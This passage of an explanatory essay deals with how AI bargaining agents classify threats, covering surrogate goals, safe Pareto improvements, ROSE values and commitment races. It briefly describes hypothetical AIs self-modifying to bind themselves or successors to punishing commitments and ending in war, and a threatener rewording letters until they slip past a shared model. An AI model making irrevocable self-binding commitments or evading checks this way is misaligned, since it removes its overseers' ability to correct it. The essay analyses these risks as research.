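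Once customers expect this, they will ignore the opinion. But an adviser that favours its own principal may still be useful to that principal. Acemoglu and Wolitzky summarise research on mediators between states, who usually cannot enforce an agreement. A mediator who wants only peace may be useless, because he tells both sides not to fight, whatever he knows. One who somewhat favours one side, and can live with an occasional war, can be more informative. By the same reasoning, when an adviser that usually takes Bob's side tells him that Alice's proposal is a fair offer, he has good reason to believe it, whereas an adviser built to avoid disputes would also call most threats fair offers.

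### When many people use one adviser

If 1,000 companies each had a different adviser that caught 90 per cent of threats, a threatening letter sent to all of them would get past about 100. If they all use the same model and it always gives the same answer to the same letter, the letter gets past all of them or none. The average is the same, but the threatener now has much more to gain by rewriting the letter until it gets past a copy of the model. Suppose finding a wording that works costs him $5,000 and each company then pays him $100. He would lose $4,000 if he targeted ten companies and make $95,000 if he targeted 1,000.

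Honest proposers face the same concentration of risk. If a supplier's 1,000 customers use independent advisers that wrongly flag its annual letter in 5 per cent of cases, it loses at most 50 customers and can survive. If they all use one model, it has a 5 per cent chance of losing all of them at once. It might reasonably mistake this for an organised boycott and respond accordingly.

A second adviser helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two independent advisers that each catch 90 per cent of threats would both miss only 1 per cent. But if the principal refused whatever either of them flagged, it would refuse about 96 of the 980 honest proposals instead of 49. A second copy of the same model would add neither protection nor false alarms. Models from different companies may fall in between, because developers train them on much of the same text.

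A shared adviser that reliably refuses threats does have an advantage, because threateners learn this quickly. Many of them, like the photographer in the park, go by the reputation of a whole group, so if everyone in an industry uses the same model, they have only one reputation to learn. But they will learn the model's weakest point just as quickly, so that point matters more than its average performance.

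The two sides of a dispute may also consult the same model. If the model gave both fleets the same baseline, this would remove the mismatch in the harbour. But if it tends to agree with whoever is asking, each fleet will receive a confident opinion that the other is the extorter. Each may then think the other is acting in bad faith, because it knows the other has consulted the same adviser.

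## Can agents resist threats without settling the baseline?

The two fishing fleets sent out their tugs because each adviser judged threats by its own baseline, and the advisers may never agree on one. An agent might still protect its principal without deciding who is right, if it can find a policy that works under either baseline or a way to reduce the harm the disagreement causes.

### Refusing every threat

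An agent that never gives in to threats must still identify them. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) includes a written rule for labelling threats. Under this rule, a message is a threat if the sender signals that it will worsen the other side's position or outcome unless that side gives way, as in "Lower your claim, or we will raise ours further." Mentioning what will happen if the talks fail counts as a threat only if the sender uses it as leverage.

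This is a reasonable rule for sorting transcripts, but an agent that refused everything it labels a threat would be a poor trader, because even a seller who says "Pay 90 or there is no sale" is using the failure of the talks as leverage. The agent would also have to know what "worse" is being compared with, which is the baseline problem again.

Another rule, like the test a reader applied to the green car, is to ignore anything the other side would not do if it were dealing with a rock. This rule concerns only the other side's reasons, but avoiding conflict between two agents who follow it can still require a baseline. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. One announces that he will go straight whatever happens. The other suggests tossing a coin to decide who swerves, and says that she will go straight too if he refuses. He answers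 that she would never drive into a rock on purpose, so she is threatening him, and he does not give in to threats. She can say the same about his announcement. If both follow the rule, they crash. The rule could prevent this by favouring whoever committed first, but the drivers may disagree about who that was, which is a dispute about the baseline.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested a milder policy that does not require the agent to call anything a threat. Suppose two parties have $100 to divide, the agent thinks $50 each is fair, and the other party demands $60. The agent accepts with a probability slightly below five in six. The other party then averages slightly less than $50, so it gains nothing by asking for too much, while the agent still averages about $33. The policy usually lets two agents with slightly different ideas of fairness reach a deal. But the agent still has to decide what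 is fair, and if it had thought $60 was a fair share for the other party, it would have accepted with certainty.

### Surrogate goals

Bob can also let Alice make threats but change what she threatens to do. She can spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business, or she can burn the $100. Bob minds only the advertisements, but he instructs his agent to care just as much about the burned money, which gives the agent a surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 post.

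In the earlier example, the market is worth $600 to Bob, the advertisements would cost him $800, and his departure is worth $900 to Alice. Suppose the agent gives in to threats of this size 30 per cent of the time, and Alice carries out the threats it refuses.

| What Alice threatens | Alice's average gain | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| To run the advertisements | $200 | $740 |
| To burn the money | $200 | $180 |

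Alice does equally well either way, and Bob avoids the $560 that the advertisements would have cost him on average. His remaining average loss of $180 comes from the market, which he still loses three times in ten. A surrogate goal does not stop extortion, and Baumann warns that an extorter may gain power from what it collects. He suggests combining surrogate goals with other defences.

The agent must care equally about the two outcomes, because if it gave in less often to threats to burn money, Alice would go back to threatening advertisements. But exact equality gives her no reason to prefer either threat, so she might choose advertisements anyway. Bob could tell the agent to resist threats of advertisements a little more firmly, but Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if Alice failed to notice the surrogate goal, he would then face real threats with a policy he didn't want. DiGiovanni's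 *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes making the surrogate threat slightly cheaper instead. If the agent responds to the burning of $95 as it would to $100 of advertisements, Alice's average gain rises from $200 to $203.50, which gives her a reason to switch to threatening to burn money.

Alice must also believe that the agent has this goal. But once the agent has it, the agent would rather keep it secret, because nobody can exploit a fear of burning money without knowing about it. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. He adds that if the agent is software, a threatener might be able to verify the goal by running a faithful simulation of the agent. If Alice still does not believe the agent has the goal, she makes her threat about the advertisements, the agent responds as it always did, and Bob is no worse off.

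The choice of goal matters too. Baumann's example is preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Such spheres hardly ever occur, so the goal would not distract the agent from its ordinary work. But a threatener who wanted to make a bigger threat could not do much with one sphere, and might also threaten something the principal values. Baumann suggests making the harm grow with the sphere's size. Better mining could also make spheres cheaper, and so make threats more attractive. A goal of preventing money from being burned avoids both problems, because a threatener can always threaten to burn more, and burning money always costs the amount burned.

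Yudkowsky, who independently had a similar idea, objects that the agent would not want to keep such a goal. Once it cares about spheres, it has a reason to protect them, by adopting a second surrogate goal or by deleting the first. Baumann replies that the agent could commit to making no further changes, though he isn't sure how best to build that in.

Oesterheld and colleagues see an advantage in surrogate goals for anyone who wants to avoid arguments about baselines. Bob can use one without judging whether Alice is likely to threaten him, or whether she should. If he instead offered her a fixed sum to leave him alone, he would have to estimate what her threats were worth. With a surrogate goal, his agent gives in exactly as often as it would without one, so if Alice's demand is just, she is as likely as ever to get what she is owed.

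As in the 2026 experiments, the agent still has to recognise the surrogate threat. But Bob has replaced a hard question about advertisements with an easier one about fires, since people seldom burn their own money except as a threat. The question gets harder again if the surrogate goal is dormant, so that the agent cares about spheres only when someone makes them as a threat. Baumann finds this version more elegant, but it requires telling threats from mutually beneficial trade, which he calls "quite difficult." Some threats also have no obvious surrogate. Oesterheld and colleagues mention threats that would draw in a third party and cases where the target could answer a hostile campaign with a friendly one of their own.

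Surrogate goals also help least in the cases philosophers disagree about most. If Alice expects her campaign to sell her product, she would lose those sales by burning the money instead, so she will keep threatening to run the campaign. A supplier that stops shipping because it is bankrupt cannot switch to burning money either. Only people who have no other reason to cause the harm will switch, and the predictive baseline already classifies their proposals as threats.

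### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is a special case of a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines it as a transformation *f* that replaces the parties' original strategies *p* with *f*(*p*), such that every party does at least as well under *f*(*p*) as under *p*, for every *p* they might have used. It is "safe" because nobody has to know which strategies the parties would have used. Bob's surrogate goal keeps every demand and concession the same and replaces the advertisements with a fire.

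This is useful when people disagree about what would happen without an agreement. Suppose each driver in Chicken expects the other to swerve. Neither will accept a coin toss, because each expects to do better without one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how such players can both gain without resolving their disagreement. In their example, the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. He would never choose this on his own, since swerving is better for him whatever the other does. But the drivers can use it in an agreement. They commit in advance to producing the payoffs in the last column, then write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper and reveal them together instead of driving at each other.

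| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the paper game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second driver concedes, and the first gets 8 and pays him 3 of it. Every payoff in the last column is half the original payoff plus 2.5. This keeps each driver's options in the same order and proportion, so both have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before and should make the same choices. A driver who is sure of winning still expects 5, and nobody can do worse than in the original game.

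Even without the option of conceding, the drivers can gain if they find an outsider willing to bet. The original payoffs then add up to 6 unless both drivers dare, so payments between the drivers alone cannot make both safe and better off. Instead, they can agree never to crash and sell a ticket that pays its holder 24 if both write "dare". If both do, they avoid the crash, collect their 6, pay out 24, and divide the loss so that each ends up with −9, the same as in a crash. Their incentives are unchanged, and they keep the price of the ticket. A buyer who thinks that each driver dares one time in six would value it at two-thirds. The drivers must not learn the price until they have played, because it could change what they expect of each other. The scheme still requires someone to predict what the drivers will do, but now the buyer does this, and he has no reason to exaggerate how brave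 either of them is.

The two fleets could use a method called renegotiation, in which each gives its agent a program that makes the fleet's usual demand. If the demands clash and both agents have such a program, the programs propose a less destructive way to settle the dispute. The fleets might agree to honour the result of a simulated fight between their tugs, which is one of DiGiovanni's examples of a safe Pareto improvement. The tugs would then stay in the harbour, even if each fleet still believed the other was the extorter.

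Agreeing on a particular improvement is also a bargaining problem. The drivers could have chosen a paper game that gave more of the gain to one of them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld treat this choice as a bargain in which the players play the original game if they can't agree. They tested several methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine options per player. Allowing payments made safe improvements much more common, but it also tended to make choosing between them harder, because players can use money to shift gains between them. The players also have to agree on what the original game is. If the northern fleet considers towing a legal option and the southern fleet considers it theft, they still disagree about the baseline.

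Making clashes less harmful can also lead a fleet to demand more. Suppose the northern fleet would have asked for 50 berths if a clash meant real tugs, but asks for 60 because a clash now means only a simulation. The southern fleet might have done better without the arrangement. DiGiovanni considers two conditions that could reassure it. *Participation independence* requires the northern fleet to make the same demand whether or not the southern fleet takes part. *Foreknowledge independence* requires the northern fleet to make the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that the southern fleet would not take part. If the northern fleet asks for 60 whether or not the southern fleet takes part, but would have asked for 50 if it had known there would be no simulation, it meets only the first condition. DiGiovanni leaves open whether the second is necessary.

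Applying either condition requires judging what someone would have demanded in a situation that did not arise, much as the pump maker's adviser had to judge what the supplier would have done with no hope of an increase. The baseline is now needed for the safety net rather than the proposal. The change may still be worthwhile, because the fleets can inspect a program's demands more easily than a supplier's intentions, and because a mistake about those demands no longer leads to boats being sunk.

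### Bargaining solutions

A bargaining solution is a rule for determining what each side should get, given both sides' options and payoffs. Parties who accept the same rule do not have to classify each other's messages as threats or offers. Many of these rules start from the disagreement point, the outcome if the parties fail to agree, and divide what they gain by agreeing. A party that can make the disagreement point worse for the other side may therefore get a better deal.

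Suppose a farmer can use his field in three ways, and the beekeeper next door can do nothing except pay him. The figures are invented.

| Farmer's choice | Farmer | Beekeeper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant wheat | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Plant clover | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Plant wheat and smoke out the bees | 35 | −45 | −10 |

Clover is best for the two of them together, but they still have to settle how much the beekeeper should pay for it. The CoCo ("cooperative-competitive") value is a solution for games in which players can pay each other. Its disagreement point is a fight in which each player tries to maximise their own payoff minus the other's. The farmer does this by making smoke, which leaves him with 35 and her with −45. Switching to clover raises their total by 100, which the CoCo value splits equally, so he gets 85 and she gets 5. If he had no way to make smoke, he would plant wheat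 in the fight, switching to clover would raise their total by 40, and they would end up with 60 and 30. Being able to make smoke is worth 25 to him even though he never makes any, so he has a reason to buy the equipment.

The ROSE value is meant to remove that reason. It gives the farmer 40 and the beekeeper 50. The beekeeper pays him 10 (strictly, 10 and a cent) to make clover as good for him as wheat, which is what he would plant if he thought only of his own profit. The smoke does not affect the price, because he would never make smoke for its own sake.

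In cases like this, where one player acts and the other can only pay, the ROSE value is the only solution that meets five conditions:

- each player gets at least what he or she could secure alone;
- the players do not waste possible gains;
- duplicate options make no difference;
- the player who acts never loses by having more options;
- a free power to destroy payoffs makes no difference.

The proof starts with a case where the farmer can only plant clover or press a button that gives him 40 and the beekeeper 50. He can secure 40, she can never get less than 50, and there is only 90 to share, so he must get 40 and she must get 50. The next step gives him the power to destroy payoffs, which changes nothing by the last condition. He is then also allowed to plant wheat or make smoke. Both are equivalent to pressing the button and destroying something, so they count as duplicates and again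 nothing changes. The last step takes away the button and the power to destroy. He has lost options, so he cannot get more than 40, but he can still secure 40 by planting wheat. The beekeeper gets the remaining 50.

When both players can act, the ROSE value (*random-order surplus extraction*) is calculated as if they moved in a random order. The player who moves first chooses an action and assumes that the other will respond selfishly unless paid to do something better. Let *E* be the most that a player can extract this way. For each action, the amount extracted is the largest total payoff that the other's responses could produce, minus the most that the other could get by responding selfishly. Each player's ROSE value is half of the largest possible total, plus half of the difference between that player's *E* and the other's. In the example, *E* is 40 for the farmer and 50 for the beekeeper,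 so the farmer gets 45 − 5 = 40. Destroying 100 of the other's payoff lowers both the total and the other's best selfish payoff by 100, so *E* stays the same. Under the CoCo value, it would put the destroyer 100 further ahead.

A reader asked how a baker could make a living under the ROSE value. Once he has baked a loaf, he can only sell it or throw it away, and a customer should pay him one cent because throwing it away would earn him nothing. The reply is that he should call her before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, she will agree to pay $1.01. If there is only an even chance that she will want the loaf, she can promise to pay $2.02 on the days she takes it. This covers his costs, but his profit averages only one cent a loaf, and if he forgets to call, she need pay him only one cent. Moving the bargain to an earlier date is also a choice of baseline, as it was for Elhauge and the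 man who bought the love letters.

The result also depends on how one describes the sale. If nothing happens until both sides agree on the whole deal, including the price, the ROSE value splits the gain evenly, so something worth $5 to the seller and $13 to the buyer would sell for $9. The baker's customer owes him almost nothing only because the description lets him act alone while she decides what to pay.

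The inventor of the ROSE value doubted that it was the final answer, mainly because it does not exclude conditional threats. The power to destroy makes no difference when it lowers all of the other player's options equally. But a player might acquire a booby trap that ruins every response except the one he wants. He can then gain an amount that depends on what he wanted, not on how much harm the trap could do. A trap that makes its owner 10 better off and the other player 100 worse off brings him about 10, because she gives him that much to leave it unset. If both players had perfect traps, each would have a roughly even chance of getting everything. The inventor later found a second solution that seemed to avoid the problem, discovered that it did not, and then reported a third that provably avoids it, while warning that much work remained. Some bargaining problems also have several ROSE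 solutions, so the parties might need to bargain again to choose one.

Despite these doubts, the ROSE value makes the disagreement point matter much less. If two people have settled on a division and then learn that sharks will eat them if they fail to agree, the division usually stays the same. It changes only if one of them had been using the option to walk away to limit the other's demands.

This still leaves a different kind of baseline, which is what each party would do if it were selfish and nobody could pressure it. Like other predictive baselines, it works badly when someone's ordinary conduct is wrong. If the farmer saved 40 by dumping waste in the beekeeper's pond, the beekeeper would have to pay him 40 to stop. In another example, a bomb in a shared house likes exploding and will go off unless someone gives it a dollar. An early version of the ROSE value for several players gave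 the bomb too little, so it exploded. The final version guarantees every player at least what it could secure alone, so the bomb gets its dollar, although most people would rather call the police than pay. Parties can also lie about their preferences. If the farmer convinces the beekeeper that wheat would earn him 55, she will pay him 25 for the clover.

### Baselines agreed in advance

Two parties can also agree on a baseline before either knows which one would favour it. The pump maker and its supplier could agree that the price of castings will follow a published iron index, and that any demand above the index counts as a threat. If the index has risen by 4 per cent and the supplier asks for 15 per cent more, an adviser can classify the demand as a threat using only the contract and the index.

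Such a rule doesn't have to be perfect if, as Armstrong remarked, people can adjust to a default once they know it. Suppose the index overstates the supplier's costs by $20,000 a year. A buyer that knows this can ask for $20,000 off the price before it signs. The inaccurate rule then costs the buyer nothing and may prevent a dispute that stops shipments and costs $200,000.

The adjustment depends on having something to bargain with. Nozick's slave knows the default, since his owner beats him every morning, but he can't ask for compensation because nobody sought his consent. Publishing the default would make his position worse. If he and the other slaves refused to work until the beatings stopped, an adviser that followed the published rule would classify their demand as a threat and the owner's promise to skip a beating as an offer. A small supplier with only one possible customer does sign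 a contract, but it can ask for very little in return for accepting a bad rule.

Unjust defaults are also less likely to stay settled. Suppose the southern fleet could win 50 berths by fighting, but with losses equal to 15 berths. It would accept a rule that gave it 40 berths but not one that gave it 30, because fighting is worth 35. A known default can therefore be somewhat unfair and still keep the peace, and Armstrong's remark is largely right in that range. But a fleet too weak to fight would have to accept even 10 berths, so peace is not evidence that the rule is fair.

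One of Armstrong's readers suggested using the default that people would otherwise reach by bargaining, which would save them the trouble. In his view, talks about Soviet missiles in Cuba were clearly going to end with no missiles there, so that should have been the default. Others replied that this outcome was far from clear at the time, given the American missiles in Turkey. If the parties could predict the outcome of their negotiations that well, they would have little need for the rule.

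Where no contract settles the matter, a neutral adviser working for both parties could help establish the facts. A supplier that would never show its accounts to a customer might show them to an adviser that reports only whether the supplier will close by Friday. Both sides would then act on the same prediction, and neither would have to trust what the other says about its finances. A neutral adviser can also apply a rule the parties have already chosen, and each will know that the other has received the same verdict.

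It is harder for an adviser to be neutral about which rule to choose. If one model favours established practice and another favours legal rights, the northern fleet will nominate the first and the southern fleet the second. Each fleet can test the models on old disputes to find out which one it prefers. Appointing an adviser before any dispute arises helps only if the parties do not yet know which side they will be on. Landlords and tenants nearly always know, but companies that both buy and sell may not, since a rule that favours suppliers will sometimes help them and sometimes hurt them.

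An agreement also needs two willing parties. The pump maker and its supplier want to do business for years, so both gain from knowing what counts as a threat. A racketeer has no reason to sign an agreement that classes his demands as extortion, and a shop gains little by showing him one, because the law already sets a baseline and he ignores it.

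## Can the question be left to later and better advisers?

A company that cannot agree on a baseline with its suppliers and rivals could leave the question open for now. An adviser built in five years may understand ethics and bargaining much better than today's systems, and better than the people who would have to write a rule for them.

### The case for waiting

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral questions and change their values as a result. This should happen only once the systems are coherent, well tested and aligned (roughly, they reliably do what people intended). On this view, a definition of threats written in 2026 would at best be a stopgap.

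Such a definition would probably contain mistakes. Philosophers have been revising Nozick's account since 1969, and most of the revisions have met new counterexamples. An agent that refused everything covered by the prompt in the surrogate-goal experiments would refuse some ordinary competitive bargaining. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill argued that locking in today's best guesses risks building in errors we cannot yet see. He was talking about plans for the whole future, but the argument also applies to smaller rules that are hard to change.

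A rule for refusing threats has to be hard to change, because Bob's agent deters Alice only if she believes it will stick to its policy. This also makes any mistakes in the rule hard to correct.

A reader of DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) made a further argument for leaving such problems to the AIs. The problems look technical, so AIs should be good at solving them, and a future superintelligence will have strong reasons to do so. It will also know its situation, whereas someone writing a rule today has to guess what agents will be able to threaten, promise and prove to each other in ten years.

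### What happens in the meantime

A purchasing agent that receives a supplier's ultimatum this week has to pay, refuse or stall. Its usual response is its policy towards threats, and others can learn that policy even if its owner never chose it. In the preliminary surrogate-goal trials, for example, some models tended never to give in.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes one way an agent could acquire such a policy by accident. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People typically refuse very unfair divisions, even when they play only once and refusing just costs them money. Clifton points out that this is equivalent to carrying out a costly threat. AI systems that learn from people, or alongside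 other agents, may pick up the same habit and would then carry out some threats even though nobody designed them to.

Early habits may also influence the later advisers that are supposed to correct them. If developers train new advisers on the verdicts of old ones, a tendency to treat last year's price as the baseline could survive several generations. In his 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni lists a related open question: how much future systems' attitudes to decision theory will depend on those of earlier systems and people.

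### The commitment race

Good advice is also less useful if it arrives after the agents have made binding commitments. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that care only about the future consequences of their choices. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat when yielding has the best consequences for it, even if the threatener created the danger on purpose. It also makes threats whenever it expects the victim to yield and not retaliate. Reputation usually restrains it, but not when the stakes are high enough. Whichever of two such agents commits first can largely control what the other does.

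Clifton illustrates this with the game of Chicken. If both drivers swerve, neither gains nor loses. If only one swerves, he loses 1 and the other gains 1. If they crash, each loses 10. A driver who sees that the other has thrown her steering wheel out of the window should swerve, so each wants to be the first to do so.

The danger comes when neither driver can see what the other has done. Let *q* be the probability that the other driver has already committed, and suppose she swerves if she hasn't. Committing yields (1 − *q*) − 10*q* on average, and swerving yields −*q*, so committing is better whenever *q* is less than one in ten. A driver who acts before the other can think can expect *q* to be low. If both drivers reason this way, both throw out their wheels.

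Being first here depends mostly on whether an agent commits before it learns of the other's commitment, rather than on which agent commits earlier in time. Once an agent knows of the other's commitment, it has to take it into account. An agent can therefore gain by not learning about the other side, and by stopping its reasoning before it can predict what the other side will do.

A policy of refusing threats is a commitment too, and it deters best if people hear of it before they prepare a threat, so an agent has a reason to adopt it early. But the policy needs a definition of a threat, which may take much longer to get right. In Kokotajlo's example, two artificial general intelligences (AIs with roughly human abilities in all areas) each think about the problem briefly and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand for more than the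 Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They meet many years later and end up in an all-out war.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both respectable rules for sharing gains, but they can give very different splits. Suppose two companies share a crane available 100 hours a week. An hour is worth the same to either, but the first company could use all 100 hours and the second only 50. If they don't agree, the crane stands idle. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, so each company gets 50 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each company the same fraction of the most it could gain, so the first gets about 67 hours and the second about 33. If the first company's agent insists on 67 and the second's on 50, each treats the other as a bully and the crane stands idle. That is the only damage if the agents have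 committed only to refusing. Kokotajlo's two AIs go to war because they also committed to punishing.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who foresee this problem may bind themselves before they are wise. They would benefit collectively from learning more before they commit, but each benefits individually from committing sooner. People have some protection because they find it hard to bind themselves completely, whereas an AI might do so by altering its own code. Kokotajlo has a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He asks us to imagine how badly this would have gone if she had been able to make the commitment credible.

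Clifton suggests a more careful commitment, in which an agent carries out its threat only if the other side rejects a particular split. If both agents work out the split with the same bargaining solution, neither has to carry out a threat. Clifton acknowledges that the method fails if they use different solutions, like the companies with the crane. Committing to a procedure with several rounds of offers might be more robust.

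Others have proposed that an agent should do whatever a wiser version of its earlier self would have wanted to commit to. DiGiovanni accepts that this could rescue an agent that had never thought of a fair rule. But if each agent sets its demand without regard to what the other has demanded, they are playing Chicken again, and each has a reason to dare if it expects the other to swerve. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, proposed instead that an agent avoid simulating the other side until it has committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal might stop a slight overlap between two commitments from becoming a disaster.

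These arguments show that a race is possible, but not that it is likely. Kokotajlo describes his own claims as weakly held, and DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, partly because a wider range of agents will accept fair demands than unfair ones. The pump maker's purchasing agent is unlikely to join a race by itself, since its owner can change its instructions at any time. The risk is greater for powerful systems that can bind themselves or their successors and prove that they have done so. Making such systems more transparent could help or hurt. Clifton notes that a country that watches its rival closely may detect a doomsday device while the rival is still building it, but that a driver in a game of chicken also has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it.

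### Would better advisers agree?

Waiting would be much more attractive if good advisers were bound to settle on the same baseline eventually. One reason to expect this is that many moral disagreements rest on mistakes or missing information. Two people may disagree about whether tenants are entitled to last year's rent because only one of them believes that rent controls cause housing shortages. A company may call its supplier's price increase extortion and its own increase a business decision without noticing the inconsistency. An adviser that knew more economics and checked its verdicts against each other would correct errors like these. Advisers that started far apart would move closer together, and people impressed by how often this happens may expect little disagreement to remain.

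But some disagreements, like the one over Nozick's slave, do not depend on missing facts. An adviser can resolve an inconsistency by giving up either of the conflicting views, and its choice may depend on its training. Suppose one adviser, trained on contract cases, holds that only agreements create entitlements, while another, trained on the records of commercial mediators, holds that long practice creates them too. Each can handle a counterexample by adding an exception, so both can become fully consistent and still disagree about the butcher's old price.

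*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) shows how agents can fail to cooperate even when they have no false beliefs. In one of its games, two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2, and if their choices differ, neither gets anything. An agent that wants the largest total will choose B, while one that wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible will choose S. Under a third rule, which maximises the product of the players' average payoffs, they would choose between B and S by tossing a coin that both can see. If two companies train their agents separately, one on each of the first two rules, the agents get nothing, although both know all the payoffs.

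Reasoning can still rule out some answers. Stastny and colleagues argue that no impartial rule would favour payoffs of 1 and 11 over payoffs of 15 and 10. In their experiments, agents that could follow more than one norm cooperated significantly more often than agents that could follow only one. But an agent ready to adopt the other side's norm is easier to exploit, because the other side can insist on that norm. An adviser willing to use either baseline would have the same weakness.

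DiGiovanni argues that the best way to bargain depends on whom one bargains with, so competition need not eliminate all ways but one. Suppose an agent can demand 50 or 60 out of 100. Some of its counterparts will accept 40, and the rest insist on 50, so demanding 50 always brings in 50. In a market where 90 per cent will accept 40, demanding 60 brings in 54 on average, so an agent trained there learns to demand 60. Where only half will accept 40, demanding 60 brings in 30, so an agent learns to demand 50. Each agent has learned the best policy for the market it trained in, but the two will fail to reach a deal when they meet. They will also have different ideas of what a normal deal looks like, which matters if their advisers use the predictive baseline.

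In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, one participant says they have read no convincing argument that most superintelligences will converge on notions of fairness that let them coordinate. The lack of such an argument doesn't show that they won't converge. Researchers could get some evidence by training advisers on cases from different legal and commercial traditions, then giving them the same facts about disputed proposals and increasing amounts of time to reason. If their verdicts converged as they reasoned longer, that would support the view that disagreement comes mostly from error. Testing today's commercial models would provide weaker evidence, because their agreement may come only from shared training text.

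If there is no correct answer for later advisers to converge on, that may be a reason not to leave the choice to them. DiGiovanni makes a similar argument about philosophical method, suggesting that the lack of a right way to do philosophy would be a reason to think people cannot just delegate the work to AIs. A later adviser's conclusions would then reflect the assumptions it started with, and someone has to choose those.

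### What has to be decided first

DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda for research on safe Pareto improvements divides the work in a way that would also suit the baseline problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to study now which early choices might close off later options, and to prepare to hand less urgent theoretical questions to AI assistants. By the same reasoning, a company can wait to settle whether long practice creates entitlements, but it needs to decide this year whether its agent may bind itself or a successor to one answer.

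The limits of current AI help are another reason to be selective about what to delegate. In April 2026, DiGiovanni reported from experience that models helped with some tasks but were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of context. This judgement is anecdotal and covers one specialised subject, and newer models may do better. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* predicts more broadly that AI systems' judgement in philosophy and strategy will keep lagging behind their other skills, and recommends starting early on training data and tests for this kind of judgement.

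DiGiovanni also expects it to be difficult to identify which tasks to trust an AI with when nobody can quickly check the answers. If an adviser reports that a supplier has cut off three other customers, the company can call those customers to check. But if the adviser reports that the company has a right to the old price, a persuasive mistake may look exactly like a discovery. So a company can reasonably defer on the first kind of question well before it defers on the second, and there will be no clear sign of when advisers have become good enough for both.

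### Three arrangements

A company could adopt a fixed rule now. For example, its agent could always refuse demands that break a contract and, where there is no contract, demands that leave the company worse off than it could have expected. The company could also defer completely and give its agent no rule until a better adviser supplies one. Or it could adopt a provisional rule, with a review date and a ban on irrevocable commitments.

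| Situation | Fixed rule | Full deferral | Provisional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice considers threatening Bob | She can know in advance that his agent will refuse | She has to guess from the agent's habits | She can know that it will refuse until the next review |
| The rule wrongly covers an honest proposal | The agent goes on refusing such proposals | There is no rule, but the agent's habits may have the same effect | The agent refuses such proposals until the next review |
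| Another agent has bound itself to an incompatible baseline | Neither can give way | The agent can give way, which may invite more demands | The company can change the rule, which may also invite more demands |
| The later adviser is biased | The company is unaffected | Nothing limits the damage | The company can reject the advice or reverse it later |

The provisional rule looks best on this comparison, but it deters Alice only if she cannot profit from the possibility of a change. Suppose she thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that, after she makes her threat, Bob will revise the rule and his agent will give in. That is above the 10 per cent chance at which threatening him becomes worthwhile. Bob can prevent this by applying revisions only to proposals that arrive after the review. His agent is then as firm towards a threat made before the review as it would be under a fixed rule. Alice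 could still wait for the review, or try to influence it.

A company's reasons for revising its rule also matter. DiGiovanni's agenda describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. Neither can immediately verify what the other has done, so both may lock in that demand. They could instead promise to back down if their demands clash, but each may fear that the other would exploit this promise by demanding more. A company should therefore not revise its rule just because someone has made an incompatible demand.

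Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose a better trigger in *Open-minded updatelessness*. When an agent becomes aware of a possibility it hadn't thought of when it made a commitment, it revises the beliefs it started from and checks whether the commitment still makes sense given those revised beliefs. Suppose the pump maker has a rule to refuse every demand above the contract price, and the people who wrote it never thought of a supplier that would go bankrupt at that price. They would have wanted an exception if they had, so the company can add one. A supplier that simply demands 15 per cent more has not drawn attention to anything new. An extorter may invent a new possibility, so the company still has to check the facts.

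A ban on irrevocable commitments shouldn't extend to ordinary contracts. Clifton notes that enforceable promises seem to have made large gains from trade possible, while the law typically doesn't let people who make threats ask to be locked up if they fail to carry them out. A similar rule for AI agents would let them sign contracts but not set up punishments that no one can call off. Under this rule, the companies with the crane could still fail to agree, but they could talk again next week. They could take some of those talks to an AI arbitrator if both sides trusted one. *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, a 2026 set of proposals from Forethought researchers, describes arbitration that is fast, cheap and neutral.

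TheIMain risk of a provisional rule is that an opponent may not follow it. If the southern fleet binds itself irrevocably to taking 60 berths, the northern fleet must accept 40 or fight, and opponents have more reason to try this against a fleet known never to bind itself. The ban is therefore safer when both sides adopt it and each can check that the other has. A provisional rule can also become permanent through neglect, because a company that has organised its contracts around a definition will be reluctant to change it.

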